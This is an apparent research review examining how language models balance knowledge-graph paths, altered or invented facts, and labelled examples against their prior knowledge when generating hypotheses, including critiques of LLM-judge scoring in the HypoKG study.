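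A model can also recall a lot about a disease from its name alone. Groza, Marcello and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic assessment of large language models' knowledge of rare diseases*, gave six models the names of 10,892 rare diseases and asked for their clinical features and causal genes. GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 recalled more than 60% of the documented genes. A model that can recall the gene behind a disease already has one end of a mechanism and only needs to connect the enzyme to it.

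### One path, with and without its middle

Okonkwo and colleagues calibrated their scoring on a short path:

CDO1 → cyanoamino acid metabolism → AGXT → primary hyperoxaluria type 1

The enzyme CDO1 breaks down the amino acid cysteine. AGXT, a liver enzyme, disposes of a compound called glyoxylate. When AGXT fails, glyoxylate turns into oxalate, which accumulates and damages the kidneys. This is the textbook cause of the disease, so the last step of the path is well known, but whether CDO1 is involved is an open question.

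The source-only example comes from a different path, which starts at the enzyme GSR and ends at aminoacylase-1 deficiency. The model was not given the name of that disease, and it proposed that a lack of GSR contributes to age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of sight loss. The hypothesis scored 11 out of 25, with 4 out of 5 for testability but 1 for relevance.

One hypothesis written from the full CDO1 path was that loss of AGXT makes oxalate accumulate, with CDO1 described as tangential. It scored 14, including 1 for novelty. Another, in the format of the interpretation prompt, also left out CDO1 but predicted how much oxalate would rise as AGXT activity fell. It scored 18.

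Given only the two ends of the path, a model proposed that CDO1 deficiency makes cysteine accumulate and turn into glyoxylate, which worsens the disease in patients who already carry AGXT mutations. This hypothesis scored 15, with 2 for evidence proportionality because it stated a speculative link as fact. AGXT is one of the path's two intermediate entities, and the endpoint-only prompt does not mention it, so the model must have supplied it from memory.

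That matters for one of the study's automatic measures. Full-path hypotheses mentioned 31% of the intermediate entities under the compression prompt and 34% under the interpretation prompt, but Okonkwo and colleagues give no figure for endpoint-only hypotheses, so these percentages can't show how much the models took from the path. That figure could be substantial. In *How Well Do LLMs Understand Drug Mechanisms?*, Mohan and Karaletsos (2025) gave GPT-4o the names of a drug and a disease and asked for the chain of interactions between them. On average, 37% of the intermediate entities matched a curated database.

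The calibration set also includes a full-path hypothesis with a perfect score of 25. It suggests that losing CDO1 may worsen AGXT deficiency by reducing the supply of a cofactor that AGXT needs. Its main prediction is that liver cells lacking both enzymes will accumulate more oxalate than cells lacking only AGXT. The endpoint-only hypothesis makes almost the same prediction. The full-path version has a more detailed mechanism, an extra test with vitamin B6 and more cautious wording, and it scores 5 rather than 2 for evidence proportionality. The path may have helped with the detail, but the central idea did not require it.

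### Total scores and evidence proportionality

Eight experts helped to develop the five criteria, each scored from 1 to 5. These are the averages across all six models:

| Condition | Relevance | Mechanism | Testability | Novelty | Evidence proportionality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source only | 1.01 | 3.09 | 4.04 | 2.74 | 1.55 | 12.43 |
| Full path, compression | 2.91 | 3.18 | 3.47 | 2.78 | 2.81 | 15.14 |
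| Full path, interpretation | 2.90 | 3.16 | 3.42 | 2.70 | 2.78 | 14.96 |
| Endpoints only | 3.37 | 3.23 | 3.92 | 3.58 | 2.58 | 16.68 |

The source-only relevance score is near the minimum because the prompt did not include the target, and only 4% of the hypotheses mentioned it. The models most often wrote about fatty liver disease, Alzheimer's disease and type 2 diabetes, all common and heavily studied. Okonkwo and colleagues call this disease drift, and it shows the models' prior fairly directly. A similar bias can persist when the right answer is in the prompt. Neeley, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey and improvement strategies for gene prioritization with large language models*, asked models to rank candidate genes for patients with rare diseases and found that the models favoured well-studied genes.

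Naming the disease mostly stops the drift, since 96% of endpoint-only hypotheses mention it. The endpoint-only condition also makes it possible to split the gain from a full path into two parts. With e for the enzyme, d for the disease and p for the steps between them:

E( f(y) | e, d, p ) − E( f(y) | e ) = [ E( f(y) | e, d ) − E( f(y) | e ) ] + [ E( f(y) | e, d, p ) − E( f(y) | e, d ) ]

With the compression prompt, naming the disease raised the total score by 4.25 and adding the steps lowered it by 1.54, for a net gain of 2.71. On evidence proportionality, naming the disease raised the score by 1.03 and adding the steps raised it by another 0.23, so about four-fifths of the path's apparent benefit of 1.26 came from the disease's name.

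Some of the 1.54-point loss probably comes from the wording of the prompts. The endpoint-only prompt required the model to connect the enzyme to the named disease and to state what result would refute the hypothesis. The compression prompt asked for one falsifiable prediction, without asking what would refute it, and told the model to focus on a single step. The interpretation prompt told the model not to feel pressure to reach the disease. Under the scoring guide, a hypothesis can get the top mark for relevance only if it addresses both ends, and the top mark for testability only if it includes a way to falsify it. These two criteria account for 0.91 of the 1.54 points.

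The 0.80-point difference in novelty may come more from the path itself. A model that looks for the most meaningful step will often choose the link between a disease and its known gene, as the models did with AGXT, and that link is well supported but already textbook knowledge.

Path length also had some effect. Okonkwo and colleagues counted how many steps in each path cross between types of node, for example from a pathway to a disease. With four crossings, the full path scored 17.81 under the compression prompt and 16.72 under the interpretation prompt, compared with 16.53 for the endpoints. At every other length, the endpoints scored higher. On long paths, models tended to build on one strong local step and neglect the enzyme or the disease.

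### Judges who know the condition

GPT-4o was the main judge for five of the models, and Qwen3-235B judged GPT-4o's hypotheses. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the second judge for all the hypotheses. Each judge received the enzyme, the disease, the path, the hypothesis and a line stating what information the model that wrote the hypothesis had been given.

The judges needed that line to compare claims with the evidence available. But the scoring guide also applied a different rule depending on what the model had seen. If it had seen the full path, the score depended on how intelligently the hypothesis used it. If it had seen only the two ends, the score depended on whether the proposed link rested on established biochemistry or acknowledged its uncertainty, and a plausible but unsupported link stated with confidence could score at most 3.

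The prompts made it easier for full-path hypotheses to be cautious. Both full-path prompts described the path as partial evidence of varying reliability, while the endpoint-only prompt asked for a specific mechanism and did not mention uncertainty. The 0.23-point advantage, which is a difference between averages from two scales, is therefore weak evidence that the steps themselves made the claims better grounded.

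Knowing the condition can also influence a judge directly. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate sets of story ideas on a seven-point scale. Judges scored the same sets 0.29 to 0.57 points higher on average, depending on the criterion, when told that the selection was their own instead of another model's. The proportional shift on a five-point scale would be 0.19 to 0.38 points, about as large as the advantage of the full path.

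Labels about authorship may have stronger effects than labels about evidence. The size of these effects also varies between experiments. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) found only a small, though detectable, bias when it changed the label in a text's filename. Medicine has the same concern about human assessors. The review *The impact of blinding on trial results* reports that clinical trials may overstate a treatment's benefit when the people assessing the outcome know who received it.

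Hiding the condition from judges is practical for most criteria. *SGHA* (2026), a paper on a system for finding research problems, hid the method labels from five language-model judges until they had finished scoring. HypoKG's judges could likewise have scored relevance, mechanism, testability and novelty without seeing the condition. Evidence proportionality is harder to score blind because its definition depends on the condition.

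The average advantage of 0.23 looks less general when the results are separated by model. Under the compression prompt, GPT-4o's evidence proportionality was 0.75 points higher with the path than with the endpoints. This was the largest gain of any model, and GPT-4o was also the only model with a different main judge. Without GPT-4o, the average advantage falls from 0.23 to 0.12 under the compression prompt and from 0.20 to 0.04 under the interpretation prompt. Llama-3.3-70B and BioMistral-7B, a small biomedical model, scored higher with the endpoints than with the path under the compression prompt. MedGemma-27B, a larger biomedical model, provides the strongest evidence for the path, with gains of 0.42 and 0.67 under the two prompts and the same main judge as the other models except GPT-4o.

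The judges also agreed least on this criterion. The correlation between the main and second judges was 0.668, compared with 0.839 for testability. Okonkwo and colleagues report that the judges differed by an average of 2.34 points on this five-point criterion, but by only 2.10 points on the 25-point total. Those figures are hard to reconcile, so the correlations are probably a better guide to agreement.

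### Experts without labels

Three experts with PhDs rated evidence proportionality for 55 of the paths. For each path, they read all four hypotheses in random order, without labels. The average ratings were 3.48 for the compression prompt, 3.18 for the interpretation prompt, 2.11 for endpoints only and 1.00 for source only. Full-path hypotheses were rated higher than endpoint-only ones in 90.3% of comparisons. For 50 of the 55 paths, all three experts flagged the endpoint-only hypothesis for speculative leaps.

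This is stronger evidence than the language-model scores, because a label could not have influenced the experts and they agreed well with one another. The compression prompt also outscored the endpoints by a much larger margin, 1.37 points instead of 0.23.

But even with the labels removed, an expert could often have guessed which hypotheses came from a path. The interpretation prompt produced a section headed "rationale" that discussed the path, and the compression prompt asked the model to explain why it had ignored the neighbouring steps.

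Blinding also makes the criterion hard to apply, because someone who does not know whether a model saw the path cannot choose between the two scoring rules. If the experts compared every hypothesis with the path, the endpoint-only ones lost marks for not using information that the models never had. The source-only average of exactly 1.00, the bottom of the scale, fits this explanation. It means that every such hypothesis received the lowest mark, although some, such as the one about macular degeneration, were at least testable and specific. The lowest mark makes more sense as a penalty for ignoring the path than for exaggerating the evidence.

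To avoid this difficulty, experts could break each hypothesis into separate claims and check every claim against the same path and literature, regardless of what the model had received. They could then count the unsupported claims and note which were stated as fact.

### Shuffled paths and the missing detail

Okonkwo and colleagues also shuffled the intermediate entities while keeping the enzyme, the disease and the instructions the same. This changes which entities are next to each other, unlike scrambling the relation labels in the battery graphs. They left out paths with fewer than three intermediate entities, leaving 518 of the 550.

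On average, evidence proportionality fell by a statistically significant 0.793 points under the compression prompt and 0.592 under the interpretation prompt. Novelty did not change significantly under either prompt (−0.012 and +0.105, respectively). These averages are described as covering all models, but they match the results for five models, without GPT-4o. Including it would change the falls in evidence proportionality only slightly, to 0.777 and 0.606.

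Okonkwo and colleagues take this as causal evidence that the models used the order of the steps. Whether they are right depends on which path they gave the judge. The judge's prompt had a space for a path, but they do not specify in the published description whether they filled it with the intact or the shuffled version.

Write S(a, b) for the average score of hypotheses that models wrote from path a and judges compared with path b. If the judges always saw the intact path, the fall is S(intact, intact) − S(shuffled, intact). A model that ignored the intermediate steps would write much the same text both times, so its score would hardly change, and a fall would mean that shuffling had changed the hypotheses. If the judges saw the path that the model had received, the fall has two parts:

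S(intact, intact) − S(shuffled, shuffled) = [ S(intact, intact) − S(intact, shuffled) ] + [ S(intact, shuffled) − S(shuffled, shuffled) ]

The left bracket compares the same hypotheses against different paths, so it measures only how the judge's assessment changes with the path. The right bracket measures the change in what the models wrote, but the study reports only the sum of the two.

The CDO1 path is too short for the actual control, but it illustrates the problem. Suppose its two middle entities change places:

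CDO1 → AGXT → cyanoamino acid metabolism → primary hyperoxaluria type 1

A model might ignore this order and write the textbook hypothesis that loss of AGXT causes the disease. Judged against the intact path, this hypothesis scores a 3 because it uses the strongest step, but a judge comparing it with the shuffled path could decide that it does not use the evidence and give it a 1 or a 2.

The line in the judge's prompt suggests that judges saw the shuffled version. For both full-path prompts, the line described the path "shown below" as the one the model had received, which would be false if the model had received the shuffled path and the judge saw the intact one. But the researchers could have shown judges the intact path and kept the line without noticing the mismatch.

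In another task, wrong source material made a judge harsher on the same answers. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, asked a judge to find errors in answers that human annotators had marked as error-free. The judge reported an average of 7.5 errors per answer with the correct source, 12.4 with no source and 20.9 with the source for a different question. A shuffled path still contains the right names, so it may affect a judge less.

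GPT-4o's own knowledge could also have affected the scores. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) told models to grade answers to science questions strictly against a supplied reference. When they replaced the correct reference with a random wrong one, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Judges often rejected answers that matched the wrong reference because they relied on their own knowledge. In HypoKG, if a hypothesis faithfully followed a shuffled path, GPT-4o might have marked it down because the biology was wrong. The lower score would then show that the model had used the path, but it would reflect the judge's biochemical knowledge more than how well the claim fit the evidence.

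The scores for individual models do not settle the matter. These are the evidence proportionality averages for the endpoint-only and compression prompts:

| Model | Endpoints only | Intact path | Shuffled path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 2.98 | 3.40 | 2.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.99 | 3.07 | 2.13 |
| MedGemma-27B | 2.60 | 3.03 | 2.17 |
| GPT-4o | 2.00 | 2.75 | 2.05 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2.81 | 2.59 | 1.74 |
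| BioMistral-7B | 2.09 | 1.94 | 1.74 |

Five of the six models scored lower with a shuffled path than with no path. The false steps may have misled them, or the models may have sensibly ignored those steps and lost marks under the scoring rule for paths they were given.

Shuffling lowered BioMistral-7B's score by only 0.023 under the interpretation prompt. Okonkwo and colleagues take this to mean that the model was not using the intermediate steps. However, its score was only 2.14 before shuffling, already within the range of the other models' scores after shuffling (1.72 to 2.39). A judge that gave about 2 to most hypotheses accompanied by a broken path would produce the same pattern, with the largest falls for the models that started highest. Under the compression prompt, shuffling did lower BioMistral's score significantly, by 0.197.

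The stable novelty scores are some evidence that the judge did not simply mark everything down. But the effect extended beyond evidence proportionality, as relevance, mechanism and testability together fell by about 0.48 points under the compression prompt and 0.45 under the interpretation prompt.

The researchers could resolve most of this without generating new hypotheses, by having judges score the existing ones against both the intact and the shuffled paths, with the same accompanying line. The scores would give all the terms in the equation. A large value in the right bracket would show that the order of the steps had changed what the models wrote.

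### Plausible, grounded and unverified

Okonkwo and colleagues did not test whether any of the hypotheses is true, and they present the perfect-scoring CDO1 example only to illustrate the scoring. Because no papers link most of the enzymes to their diseases, models probably could not recall the connection directly, but there is also little published evidence for checking their answers. Some pairs may be missing from the literature because the enzyme has no effect on the disease. The benchmark in *Toward Reliable Scientific Hypothesis Generation* (2025) does test whether biomedical hypotheses are true, using relations extracted from published articles. To settle the CDO1 hypothesis, researchers would need to measure oxalate in AGXT-deficient liver cells with and without CDO1.

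## Known, new and altered facts in a knowledge graph

The training data of the models tested on HypoKG probably covered many of the steps in the paths, such as the role of AGXT, so it is hard to say what a path added beyond what the models had already learned. Several groups have controlled for this. Some compare facts a model learned in training with facts the researchers invented, and others change a known fact in the graph and record which version the model repeats. These are question-answering studies with one correct answer per question, so only some of the findings carry over to hypotheses.

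### Public medical facts and invented ones

In *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge*, Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026) gave medical questions to four OpenAI models, from the small GPT-4.1-nano to GPT-5.2, with and without help from a knowledge graph. To test public knowledge, they used PrimeKG, a biomedical graph of drugs, diseases, symptoms and genes, and questions from MedQA, a multiple-choice test in the style of the US medical licensing exam.

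They tried two ways of retrieving facts from the graph. The simple method found the graph entries closest in meaning to the question and pasted their neighbouring triples into the prompt. In the other, GPT-4.1 worked as an agent. It matched terms in the question to graph entries, wrote a database query, ran it, and revised it up to twice if it failed or returned nothing. The answering model then received the results. This tests retrieval as well as the use of context.

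For new knowledge, they generated a graph of fictional drugs, diseases and symptoms, and wrote 150 four-option questions answerable from the graph. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | MedQA, no graph | MedQA, simple method | MedQA, agent | Invented facts, no graph | Invented facts, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 71.3 | 69.3 | 72.7 | 23.3 | 98.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.7 | 79.3 | 82.0 | 22.0 | 100.0 |
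| GPT-4.1 | 89.3 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 23.3 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 21.3 | 100.0 |

The largest change on MedQA was a drop of 3.4 points, about five questions out of 150, which is within the margin of error. On invented facts, the agent raised accuracy from roughly chance to about 100%. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru conclude that a graph helps only when it supplies something the model lacks. They developed the graph database used in the tests, so finding no gain on public data went against their interests.

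But the two tests differ in more than the novelty of the facts. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru wrote the invented questions from the graph, so the graph always contained the answer. A MedQA question describes a patient and may require several facts and some judgement. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru do not report how many of these questions PrimeKG could answer. The agent's queries returned something for 82% of them, but not necessarily the information needed to answer them.

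GPT-4.1-nano's scores are another reason the MedQA result can't establish that the models already knew what the graph contained. The model got 29% of the questions wrong without the graph, and the agent raised its score by only 1.4 points. The gain may have been small because PrimeKG lacked the facts the model needed, because the agent didn't find them, or because the model failed at reasoning rather than recall.

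A second experiment makes a fairer comparison. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru put 24 textbook facts about which drug treats which disease into the same graph as 80 invented facts. Without the graph, all four models scored 100% on the textbook facts and between 22.5% and 32.5% on the invented ones. With it, they scored 100% on both. The models did not need the graph for the textbook facts. Since their scores on those facts could not rise, the experiment does not show whether they read them from the graph when they had it.

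The researchers also answered the same questions with a short program that used no language model. It looked up the disease in the graph and chose the matching option. It scored 100% on both kinds of fact, so the questions required only a lookup. In a related test with 40 other invented facts, pasting the source text into the prompt also gave 100%, so the graph format was no more accurate than ordinary prose.

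### Published facts that a model cannot recall

A model does not necessarily know a fact just because it is public. Canedo drew questions from Wikidata, a public database that the six models had almost certainly seen in training. On questions that needed one fact, the models scored about 0.70 higher on a scale from 0 to 1 with the right graph than without it, even though they could use their own knowledge in both conditions. When Canedo supplied the wrong graph, they averaged 0.551 on questions they could answer unaided and 0.006 on the rest. Whether the model can recall the fact matters more than whether the fact is public, and researchers can check recall by asking the model before they supply the graph.

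Models can also answer questions about facts that look new. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru asked models about 13 drugs that US regulators approved in 2026, after most of the models' training data ended. Without the graph, the models still chose the right drug about 84% of the time. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru attribute this to drug names, which often indicate a drug's type. For example, "-penem" marks a class of antibiotics and "-trelvir" a class of antivirals. The models consistently failed on only one drug, pivekimab sunirine, which treats a rare blood cancer.

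Names may not explain all of this, because the models could have read about some of these treatments. A drug usually goes through years of published trials before approval. The models matched navepegritide to achondroplasia, a form of dwarfism, in about half of their attempts, although the drug's name gives little hint of its use.

Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *SynthWorlds*, avoided both problems by renaming everything. They turned 161,000 Wikidata facts into two sets of documents with identical sentences, one with real names and one with invented names, so that Geoffrey Hinton became Caleb Ardent. The difference in performance is the knowledge advantage gap:

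KA = P(real names) − P(invented names)

Without documents, the gap on questions that required several facts was about 20 points out of 100, because the models scored almost zero in the invented world. A single document search widened the gap by 4.0 points for GPT-5-mini and 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The search tool, which itself relied on a language model, found fewer of the right documents when the names were unfamiliar. When Gu and colleagues put the right documents in the prompt, the gap disappeared or reversed. A model's memory can therefore affect which evidence a system finds, and experiments that paste a graph into the prompt miss this effect.

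### Changing the answer in the graph

An altered fact can show whether a model is using the graph or its memory, even when the model already knows the answer. *GRACE* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the currency of the country whose capital is Paris. If an experimenter changes the answer in the graph to the French franc, a model that follows the graph should answer "French franc", while one that relies on memory should still answer "euro".

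*Measuring Contextual Adherence in LLM-based Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs*, a 2026 master's thesis by Dell'Oro, applied this test to 1,462 general-knowledge questions, each with its own graph. Dell'Oro replaced the correct answer everywhere in the graph, at four levels of alteration. In the thesis's example, Benjamin Franklin becomes Thomas Washington (slight), Yi Zhou (significant), Benjamjam Franklerford (comical) or, at the fourth level, a meaningless string of eight characters. For years and numbers, Dell'Oro used progressively larger errors.

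An answer is adherent if it matches the altered graph, resistant if it matches the original answer, and incorrect if it matches neither. Dell'Oro also asked each question without a graph to find out what the model believed. Writing m for that answer and a for the answer with the graph, the two main measures are:

prior bias = P( a is wrong | m is wrong ), with the unaltered graph

context bias = P( a matches the altered graph | m is correct ), with an altered graph

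Both measures come from *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024), which altered text documents and found that models followed them less often as the alterations grew. A model with high prior bias often keeps a mistaken belief when given correct evidence, while one with high context bias often drops a correct belief when given false evidence. High context bias is dangerous in a medical assistant, but here it is useful as evidence that the model read the graph.

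Dell'Oro compared three methods of finding paths through the graph:

- Reasoning on Graphs (RoG) uses a small trained model to propose up to three sequences of relations, and a search then fills in the names.
- Graph-Constrained Reasoning (GCR) also uses a small trained model, but restricts its output so that it can write only paths that exist in the graph. It produces ten.
- Think-on-Graph (ToG) lets the answering model explore the graph one step at a time.

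GPT-4.1-nano answered all the questions, and the larger GPT-4.1 answered 86 of them. These are the percentages of adherent answers. For ToG, they cover only the questions for which it found a path.

| Method | Model | Unaltered | Slight | Significant | Comical | Meaningless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCR | GPT-4.1-nano | 87 | 64 | 52 | 63 | 24 |
| GCR | GPT-4.1 | 88 | 60 | 57 | 62 | 41 |
| RoG | GPT-4.1-nano | 80 | 50 | 39 | 42 | 7 |
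| RoG | GPT-4.1 | 91 | 42 | 40 | 42 | 14 |
| ToG | GPT-4.1-nano | 29 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| ToG | GPT-4.1 | 45 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 0 |

ToG found no path for more than three-quarters of the questions with GPT-4.1-nano and about half with GPT-4.1, so Dell'Oro excluded it from the bias calculations. For the other two methods, Dell'Oro counted only questions where the search found at least one correct path, so that an unsuccessful search would not count as a failure to follow the graph.

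| Method | Model | Prior bias (%) | Context bias, slight (%) | Significant (%) | Comical (%) | Meaningless (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCR | GPT-4.1-nano | 16 | 72 | 59 | 69 | 28 |
| GCR | GPT-4.1 | 24 | 72 | 76 | 73 | 50 |
| RoG | GPT-4.1-nano | 24 | 57 | 46 | 50 | 8 |
| RoG | GPT-4.1 | 11 | 53 | 49 | 51 | 16 |

### Why the models did not follow the graph

On questions that GPT-4.1-nano could answer alone and for which GCR found a correct path, the model gave the graph's answer 95% of the time when the graph was true and 72% of the time when it had been slightly altered. The 72% is better evidence that the model reads the graph, since memory is unlikely to supply the altered name. It may understate how often the model reads a true graph, because the model could read an altered fact and then reject it for contradicting its memory.

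Competition from memory does not explain all the failures. The model followed the altered graph slightly less often (67% of the time) on questions it could not answer alone, where memory should have interfered less. Those questions may be harder, or the correct path may have been difficult to pick out from the ten supplied.

Adherence also falls for different reasons in different systems, so a fall does not by itself measure the prior. For GPT-4.1-nano with GCR, adherence fell by 40 points when alterations went from slight to meaningless, but resistant answers rose by only 11. Most of the loss came from a rise in answers that matched neither version. For GPT-4.1 with RoG, adherence fell by 28 points and resistant answers rose by 27, so the model seems to have returned to its memory.

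The order of the alterations is uncertain too, because models usually followed comical names more often than significant ones. A comical name may still look like the right kind of answer, while a significant change can replace the correct answer with something from a different category. The thesis also prints the same instructions for altering places as for people, including the requirement for a first and last name. If Dell'Oro used them, many of the 500 questions about places had a person's name as the altered answer.

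The prior bias figures are less reliable. Dell'Oro checked 100 of the supposedly wrong answers that the models gave without a graph and found that 44 were valid, for example because the official answer was incomplete. Many questions therefore went into the wrong group. For GPT-4.1, the figure depends on only about 20 questions. The measure also counts any wrong answer, even one that differs from the model's original mistake.

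Another reason for caution about the context bias figures is that the prompt told models to answer "based solely on the reasoning paths" and warned that the answer might look incorrect or incomprehensible. Models would probably have followed the paths less if the prompt had invited them to use their own knowledge.

### Absurd evidence and the wording of the question

In medicine, *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, 2026) found that models accepted evidence almost regardless of how absurd it was. The researchers took 203 questions about whether a treatment worked better than an alternative, along with reports of the relevant clinical trials, and replaced the treatment's name with a made-up word, an unrelated drug, an object such as a bowling ball, or a poison. Nine models mostly drew the same conclusions as before. Even when the prompt encouraged scepticism, no model's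 average rate of choosing "uncertain" rose by more than 13 percentage points.

This doesn't necessarily contradict Dell'Oro's results, because the tasks were different. Mo and colleagues changed the name in both the question and the evidence, and the only possible answers were "higher", "lower" and "no difference". No model had a remembered result for bowling balls that could conflict with the trial reports. In Dell'Oro's test, the altered fact was the answer itself, and the model had often learned the true one. Models may be more likely to accept a false fact, even an absurd one, when they haven't learned a specific alternative.

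How much a model relies on memory or context also depends on the prompt's wording. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models false statements, such as that London is the capital of Poland, and then asked about the same facts. Larger models tended to rely more on memory, but replacing the question with a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of Poland is" could shift a model's reliance on memory by as much as 95 percentage points. A context bias of 72% therefore describes a model with a particular prompt and cannot be assumed for other tasks.

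Removing a fact can be as informative as changing it. Pham and colleagues cut a necessary link from each of 4,028 graphs and included "insufficient information" among the four answer options. With RAPTOR, a system that organises documents into layers of summaries, the answering model chose that option only 53% of the time. About 99% of the cut graphs contained the words "Unknown entity", which should have made the missing link easier to notice.

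### From answers to hypotheses

Hypothesis studies can borrow the practice of testing a model's memory first. Researchers could ask a model about each triple separately and mark the ones it can neither recall nor guess. If one of those triples appears in a hypothesis, it almost certainly came from the prompt. This would settle some cases where either memory or the graph could have supplied a fact.

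The gain from 22% to 100% does not transfer to hypothesis generation. A model can't reliably answer a question about a fictional drug without the relevant fact, so it has to use the graph. When asked for a hypothesis, it can ignore every new triple and still write something plausible from memory. A score near 100% is therefore closer to an upper limit on how much a model will use the graph for hypotheses than to a forecast of it.

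The conclusion that known facts add nothing is even less likely to hold for hypothesis generation. A factual question indicates which fact is relevant, but a model writing a hypothesis must choose from everything it knows about a subject. It may know two facts about a coating and connect them only when a graph places them side by side. The graph would then contribute something useful even though it contained no new facts, and a test made of separate factual questions could not detect that contribution.

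One of Gu and colleagues' tasks is closer to hypothesis generation because it requires many small choices and no single fact settles it. An agent had to get from one page to another, such as from Geoffrey Hinton to Ryan Reynolds, using only the links on each page. When GPT-5-mini saw only the links, its success rate was about 30 points higher with real names. Letting it read the pages narrowed this gap by only 9.3 points, whereas in question answering the right documents had removed the advantage of memory. *Task Matters* (2025) also found that conflicts between context and memory do much more damage in tasks that require a lot of knowledge. Both results suggest that a model's prior knowledge influences hypotheses more than short factual answers.

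A good hypothesis also has to combine information from the prompt and from memory. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) tests this by changing one link in a graph and asking two-step questions. For example, if a prompt says that Paris is in Italy and asks which language most people there speak, the model needs both the false link from the prompt and its stored knowledge of Italy. Models often ignored the changed link or relied so heavily on the prompt that they failed to use their stored knowledge. Training them on such examples did not reliably fix either problem.

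Dell'Oro's three categories are too simple for hypotheses. A hypothesis can follow an altered triple in one sentence and contradict it in the next, or be too vague to do either, as may have happened with the false triples in the battery graphs. A better test would alter a fact that changes what the hypothesis should predict. For example, an experimenter could state in the solar-cell graph that a water-repellent coating speeds up moisture uptake. A model that uses this triple should advise against the coating, while one that relies on memory will probably recommend it. Experiments that reverse laboratory results apply the same idea to data.

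The experimenter could then add a triple about an invented coating, about which the model has no prior knowledge. If the model uses the invented coating but ignores the reversed fact, it is probably relying on memory instead of the graph for that fact. If it uses neither, it may not be using the graph at all.

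## Hypotheses drawn from labelled examples

A labelled example gives a model only an item and its class, so the model has to work out the rule, whereas a triple gives it a finished statement that it can copy into a hypothesis. In a typical task, the model receives 30 hotel reviews, some by real guests and some invented, and has to say what distinguishes the two groups. It might answer that genuine reviews mention both good and bad points. The rule's score is the share of new reviews that a model sorts correctly by applying it. The two classes are the same size, so guessing would score about 50%.

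Liu and colleagues removed the examples to see how much the rules depended on them. Besides hotel reviews, they used unhealthy online comments, funny Reddit posts, chest X-rays with and without pneumonia, and cases where an image model does or does not report an object that isn't there. They tried three ways of generating rules:

- Input-output prompting shows the model 30 examples once and asks for five rules.
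- Iterative refinement also tests the rules on separate labelled data, then returns the best five to the model with their accuracies. It does this three times.
- HypoGeniC collects examples that the current rules get wrong and asks the model for new rules that would handle them.

These are the accuracies for GPT-4o, averaged over the five tasks:

| Method | Best rule, no examples | Best rule, examples | Mean of five rules, no examples | Mean of five rules, examples |
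|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-output prompting | 68.62 | 68.56 | 62.12 | 62.72 |
| Iterative refinement | 70.38 | 70.20 | 66.76 | 66.68 |
| HypoGeniC | 68.66 | 67.18 | 63.76 | 63.04 |

The examples made almost no difference. With input-output prompting, the best rules from Qwen2-VL-72B scored 64.98 without examples and 63.80 with them. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, which refused one of the tasks, the scores were 64.4 and 64.1. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model's prior dominates hypothesis generation.

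However, only input-output prompting gives a true no-context baseline. In the other two methods, a model that saw no examples still learned how well its earlier rules had performed on labelled data. With no examples in either prompt, mean accuracy was 62.12 for input-output prompting and 66.76 for iterative refinement, so feedback from labelled data improved the rules by more than four points. Liu and colleagues accept that data help to select hypotheses, and their claim concerns only the examples in the prompt.

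The averages also combine gains and losses. With input-output prompting, examples raised the mean accuracy by 3.7 points for unhealthy comments and 2.7 for hotel reviews, but lowered it by 2.7 for X-rays. In the published samples, the hotel-review rules generated with and without examples are almost identical, and in both, truthful reviews are balanced. The X-ray rule generated without examples uses fluid around the lungs as a sign of pneumonia, while the one generated with examples uses visible airways in clouded lung tissue. Both signs are medical knowledge that a model could recall.

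### Flipped and random labels

Liu and colleagues also flipped every label, so that invented reviews were labelled genuine, and in another condition assigned the labels at random. Accuracy mostly stayed within 3 points of its level without examples. The largest drop, about 4.5 points, came from flipping the labels on hotel reviews.

If GPT-4o had followed the flipped labels completely, it would have proposed the opposite rules, and mean accuracy would have fallen from 62.7% to about 37%. It actually fell to 59.96%, about a tenth of that drop. When each example appeared next to its label instead of in a group, flipping lowered the mean by less than one point. The model that applied the rules may have made these drops smaller, since it could ignore a rule that seemed backwards.

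Accuracy can also stay steady while the rules change a lot. On hotel reviews, flipping the labels changed nearly half of the individual predictions. For example, if 65 of 100 predictions are correct at first, and flipping turns 27 of them wrong and corrects 22 others, accuracy falls only to 60% although 49 predictions have changed. On the other four tasks, few predictions changed, so the prior had a much stronger influence there.

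A smaller experiment suggests that the model reads the examples and rejects those whose labels don't match the text. Liu and colleagues asked the model for a rule describing positive reviews and a list of the examples that supported the rule. They gave it six examples, up to five of which were negative reviews labelled as positive. Even when five were mislabelled, the model avoided listing them, so it must have detected that they were negative.

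Liu and colleagues presented this work at EMNLP in November 2025, but the models they tested date from 2024. Evidence from newer models comes from a related task, in which the model predicts a class directly without having to write a rule. Zhao, Voinea and Mabesoone (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of In-Context Learning Strategies for Peptide Property Prediction*, gave GPT-6.1 Sol and several other models between 120 and 328 labelled peptides (short chains of amino acids). They compared correct labels, deliberately wrong labels and no examples, and concluded that language models use both the examples and their training. Peptide chemistry is also a less familiar subject than hotel reviews, so the difference in results may not be due to the models alone.

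### Familiar tasks and the model that applies the rule

Plenty of published advice covers how to spot a fake review or what makes a joke funny. So a model's guess before it sees any labelled examples may already be about as good as any short rule, in which case the examples can add little.

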